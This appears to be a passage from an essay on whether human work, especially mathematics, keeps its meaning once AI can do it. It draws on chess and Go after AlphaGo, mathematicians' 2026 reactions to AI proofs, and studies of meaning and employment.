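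Wu's participants never heard that anyone's work was redundant, so the study can't show how knowing this affects people. They may have been bored because working alone felt slow after working with ChatGPT. If so, that is a problem for anyone who plans to use an AI for some questions and keep others for herself. The number theorist, for example, might find that the conjecture she saved has become tedious.

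An older study points the other way. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin gave houseplants to residents of an American nursing home. They told residents on one floor that they were responsible for looking after their plants, and residents on another that the nurses would water them. Three weeks later the first group was happier and more active than the second. The nurses could easily have watered all the plants, so the task was an arranged one, and knowing that didn't stop the residents from benefiting. But Langer and Rodin also gave the first group a talk about taking charge of their lives and let them make more choices of other kinds, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the plants.

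The evidence from mathematics is mainly anecdotal. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes adding what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia and founded a machine-learning start-up. He never wrote out a proof, and hoped that some bright young mathematician would. He now thinks that was stupid, because claiming the result, even without a proof, removed anyone's incentive to write it up. But he is talking about careers, in which credit goes to whoever is first. A mathematician who no longer needed a career might still enjoy working out the proof.

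None of these experiments tested people on a hard task they had chosen because it interested them, which is the case Suits cares about. Someone could recruit experienced puzzle solvers, give them all the same difficult problem for several weeks, and tell a random half that a computer had already solved it. Everyone who does a crossword knows that the setter has the answer, so people can enjoy a puzzle even when they know someone already has the answer. The experiment would show whether this knowledge matters more when the problem takes three years and the solver had hoped to tell other people something new.

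### Chess and Go

Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo four games to one in March 2016. Most professionals had expected him to win. He retired in November 2019, at 36. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that losing had felt like the collapse of his whole world, and that he could no longer enjoy Go.

Lee's retirement is the pessimists' best evidence, but he had other reasons to retire. He had left South Korea's association of professional players in 2016 after a dispute over its rules and fees, and younger players were overtaking him. His rivals lost to the same machines, and most kept competing. Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, wept during his match against AlphaGo in 2017 but continued to compete for years.

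Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Kasparov played professionally for another eight years. The website Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and claimed more than 200 million by 2025. Many of those accounts are idle or duplicates, and much of the growth came from lockdowns and a television series about a chess prodigy. Still, these figures give no sign that the game has lost its point.

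Go has done less well. Japan's annual leisure survey shows a long fall in the number of players, though most of the fall came before AlphaGo. In South Korea, Myongji University decided in 2024 to close its Go department, which had opened in 1997. Young Koreans were already turning to other games, so AI is at most part of the explanation.

Professionals who kept playing Go got better at it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have played. The quality of players' moves had changed little for decades but rose markedly after programs like AlphaGo appeared. Players also made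 more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be good, which had not been true earlier.

It isn't clear how much of this is discovery. A player can be the first person to play a move in a recorded game even though she learned it from a program. Shin and his colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged people to break with tradition and explore. Even if they are right, better moves don't show that players find Go more worthwhile, since Lee might have played better than ever if he had kept competing but enjoyed it less.

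Chess has also survived with the help of a rule that bans players from consulting a computer during a game, though they may study with one at home. When people say that chess outlived the machines, they mean chess played under this rule. Correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move, gives some idea of what happens without it. Its international federation lets players use computers, and at the highest level nearly every game now ends in a draw.

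### What mathematicians say in 2026

Klowden and Tao take chess as a precedent for mathematics. If an AI can match experts at everything, they prefer what they call a Copernican view. People still care more about the Earth than about other planets, even though it isn't the centre of the universe, and they can care about human thought in the same way. Klowden and Tao consider three other responses and like none of them. Mathematicians could treat their subject as the manipulation of symbols, so that it makes no difference who does it. They could insist that human thought has some special quality no machine can share, though the list of such qualities would keep shrinking. Or they could agree that human thinking is obsolete and stop.

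One weakness of comparing mathematicians to chess players is that other people use what mathematicians prove, and universities employ mathematicians partly for that reason. Chess players never claimed that the rest of the world needed their games. Mathematics also has no rule that a proof counts only if a human found it.

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI will soon surpass them. *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, February 2026) reports that a high school student asked the Fields medallist Martin Hairer whether mathematics would lose some of its magic. Hairer answered that it was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. In July, another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that within a few years AI would be superhuman at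 mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls that prediction irresponsible, especially because it demoralises the young. He argues that proof is how mathematicians check discoveries and that the discoveries themselves are mostly concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula like the quadratic formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman and his collaborators have proved that certain black holes are stable, in well over two thousand pages. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why they are stable, and he would be glad if an AI took over the technical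 part.

His optimism depends on his belief that AI won't invent the concepts too. He thinks people who worry about their place in a world where machines surpass them have already conceded the premise he disputes. So his essay gives the number theorist a reason to doubt that she will become redundant, but very little advice about what to do if she does.

Mathematicians who have watched an AI solve something of theirs sound less cheerful. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, twice saw an OpenAI model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He called the experience "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a complicated mix of feelings about results OpenAI announced in August. The results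 included progress on a question he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school, which had led to some of his proudest work. He was also impressed, and cared deeply about the answers. Klainerman reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies probability, said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. By contrast, The Decoder quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who did weeks of routine work in a day with an AI and felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra as well.

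The most prominent protest came on 11 September, when 25 Fields medallists published a joint letter. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and said that understanding takes time and contact between people. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that they also warned of losing the "human transmission chain", because ideas from an AI won't be fully alive until willing mathematicians develop them and fit them into the subject. On this view, mathematicians would still have essential work after an AI had proved everything, but it would be essential to other mathematicians, and there may be too few of them to keep one another employed.

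The Association for Human Mathematics, announced the next day, has come closest to adopting something like the chess rule. Members promise in public not to work for AI companies and not to publish text written by an AI. They can also promise to do their core mathematical work without AI, but this is optional, according to the founding announcement, Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026). By October more than 1,000 people had joined, according to iXBT Live's *Более 1000 математиков обязались отказаться от использования ИИ в своих исследованиях*. The article says all of them have given up AI in their research, which the announcement contradicts.

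Guo (2026) takes almost the opposite position in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposing to judge a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have produced, even if a person did it by hand. Mathematicians would get credit for what was left, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept. Chess federations, by contrast, award the grandmaster title for play that a phone could have improved on. Under Guo's system, mathematicians would lose credit each time the tools got better, and in a post-instrumental world they would get none. Whether people keep doing mathematics, as they have kept playing chess, may depend as much on how mathematicians decide to award credit as on what AI can do.

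In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a discussion draft for Dutch mathematicians, Brune and van Erven (2026) point out that many difficult problems interest nobody, and that the famous ones excite people because a community with a long tradition wants to know the answers. They conclude that people should choose which questions get attention and decide what belongs in the canon of mathematics. This resembles the case for local meaning, except that mathematicians would choose the questions and leave many of the answers to AI.

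None of these mathematicians asks for a set of problems that AI must leave alone, although some of their complaints could support such a request. In a September post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao says that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", so that such problems may become scarce. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Klainerman shares this fear and proposes a consortium of universities and foundations that would give researchers powerful AI and guarantee that their unpublished ideas stay private. The consortium would protect mathematicians from the AI companies, but it would not slow the depletion of open problems.

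These views come from people who chose to speak, most of them eminent, in a year when the news changed monthly. Better evidence will come from what people do. Klainerman says that many young researchers already wonder whether a career in mathematics makes sense. If applications for doctoral places in mathematics hold up through the early 2030s, and people who could ask an AI still fill seminars to hear one another explain things, the subject will have survived much as chess did. If universities stop paying for research but teachers and retired engineers continue the seminars in the evenings, people will still practise mathematics but no longer as a profession, and those in this debate will disagree about whether the subject has survived.

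### Whether local goods could make up for the loss

Lederman expects family, friendship and art to more than make up for the end of needed work, while Scripter thinks that some losses have no substitute. Lederman adds that pessimists forget how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, who couldn't find a job that left him any time, so he gave up, cycled to Tibet and back, and started reading philosophy. Luo's 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" appealed to overworked young people all over China. Klainerman also expects that people with less compulsory work would have more time for their families and for learning, in answer to his colleague Gregory Conti, who fears that they would lose their reasons to strive.

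In the largest relevant survey, *What Makes Life Meaningful? Views From 17 Advanced Economies* (2021), the Pew Research Center asked 18,850 adults to describe in their own words what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives and what kept them going. In the median country, 38% mentioned family, 25% their job or occupation, and 19% material well-being, which included having enough to live on. Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17 places. Spaniards mentioned health most often, South Koreans material well-being, and people in Taiwan their society and its institutions.

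Pew counted how many people mentioned each thing, not how much it matters to them, so these numbers don't show that people could lose work and keep what matters most. Suppose that a nurse's family contributes 10 to the meaning of her life and her work contributes 4. If she loses the work, her family has to contribute 14 to keep the total the same. That would depend on how much more meaning she would get from seeing her family more often, which she can't tell a pollster if she has never tried it. Her family might even contribute less than 10, if part of its meaning was that she supported them.

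The survey also doesn't show whether people weigh these things correctly. A man may tell Pew he lives for his work and discover when he retires that he was wrong. Another may say the same and be right, but a philosopher could still think he should have cared more about his children. Counting answers can't establish how much a good afternoon with a brother is worth compared with saving a stranger's life.

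Experiments can at least measure what people will give up in order to work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where there were very few jobs. They offered some refugees paid work for several weeks, gave others the same amount of money without requiring work, and compared both groups with a third. The work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did. When the paid work ended, 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

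The refugees who got only the money had their families around them and plenty of time, but they didn't get the benefits that the others got from working. That counts against Lederman's view. But they were living in a crowded camp after fleeing for their lives, so their experience is a poor test of leisure. The jobs also existed only because the researchers created them for the experiment, so people benefited from something close to an arranged task. That should support Bostrom's view at least as much as the pessimist's.

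### A world that still needed people

Everyone in these studies lived in a world where people really needed help and there were real discoveries left to make. The students who built Lego figures for no purpose could go back to degrees that would lead to useful jobs. Most chess players have other work and may enjoy chess partly as a rest from it. After Lee Sedol stopped competing, he could still have trained for a job that helps people, such as nursing.

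This could have made redundancy look easier to bear than complete redundancy would be, because people can put up with a pointless afternoon or hobby when the rest of the week has a point. It could also have made redundancy look harder to bear. Gowers and Yuen learned their trade when only people could prove theorems, and their colleagues still honour whoever proves one first. A child who grew up with an AI that could prove any theorem might resent it no more than children now resent calculators. The data don't show which effect is larger.

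Researchers can't solve this problem by making the experiments bigger. Even if an AI met every need and answered every question in a village for ten years, while psychologists interviewed the residents every year, the residents would know that people outside still fell ill, and anyone who missed nursing could move away and work on an understaffed ward.
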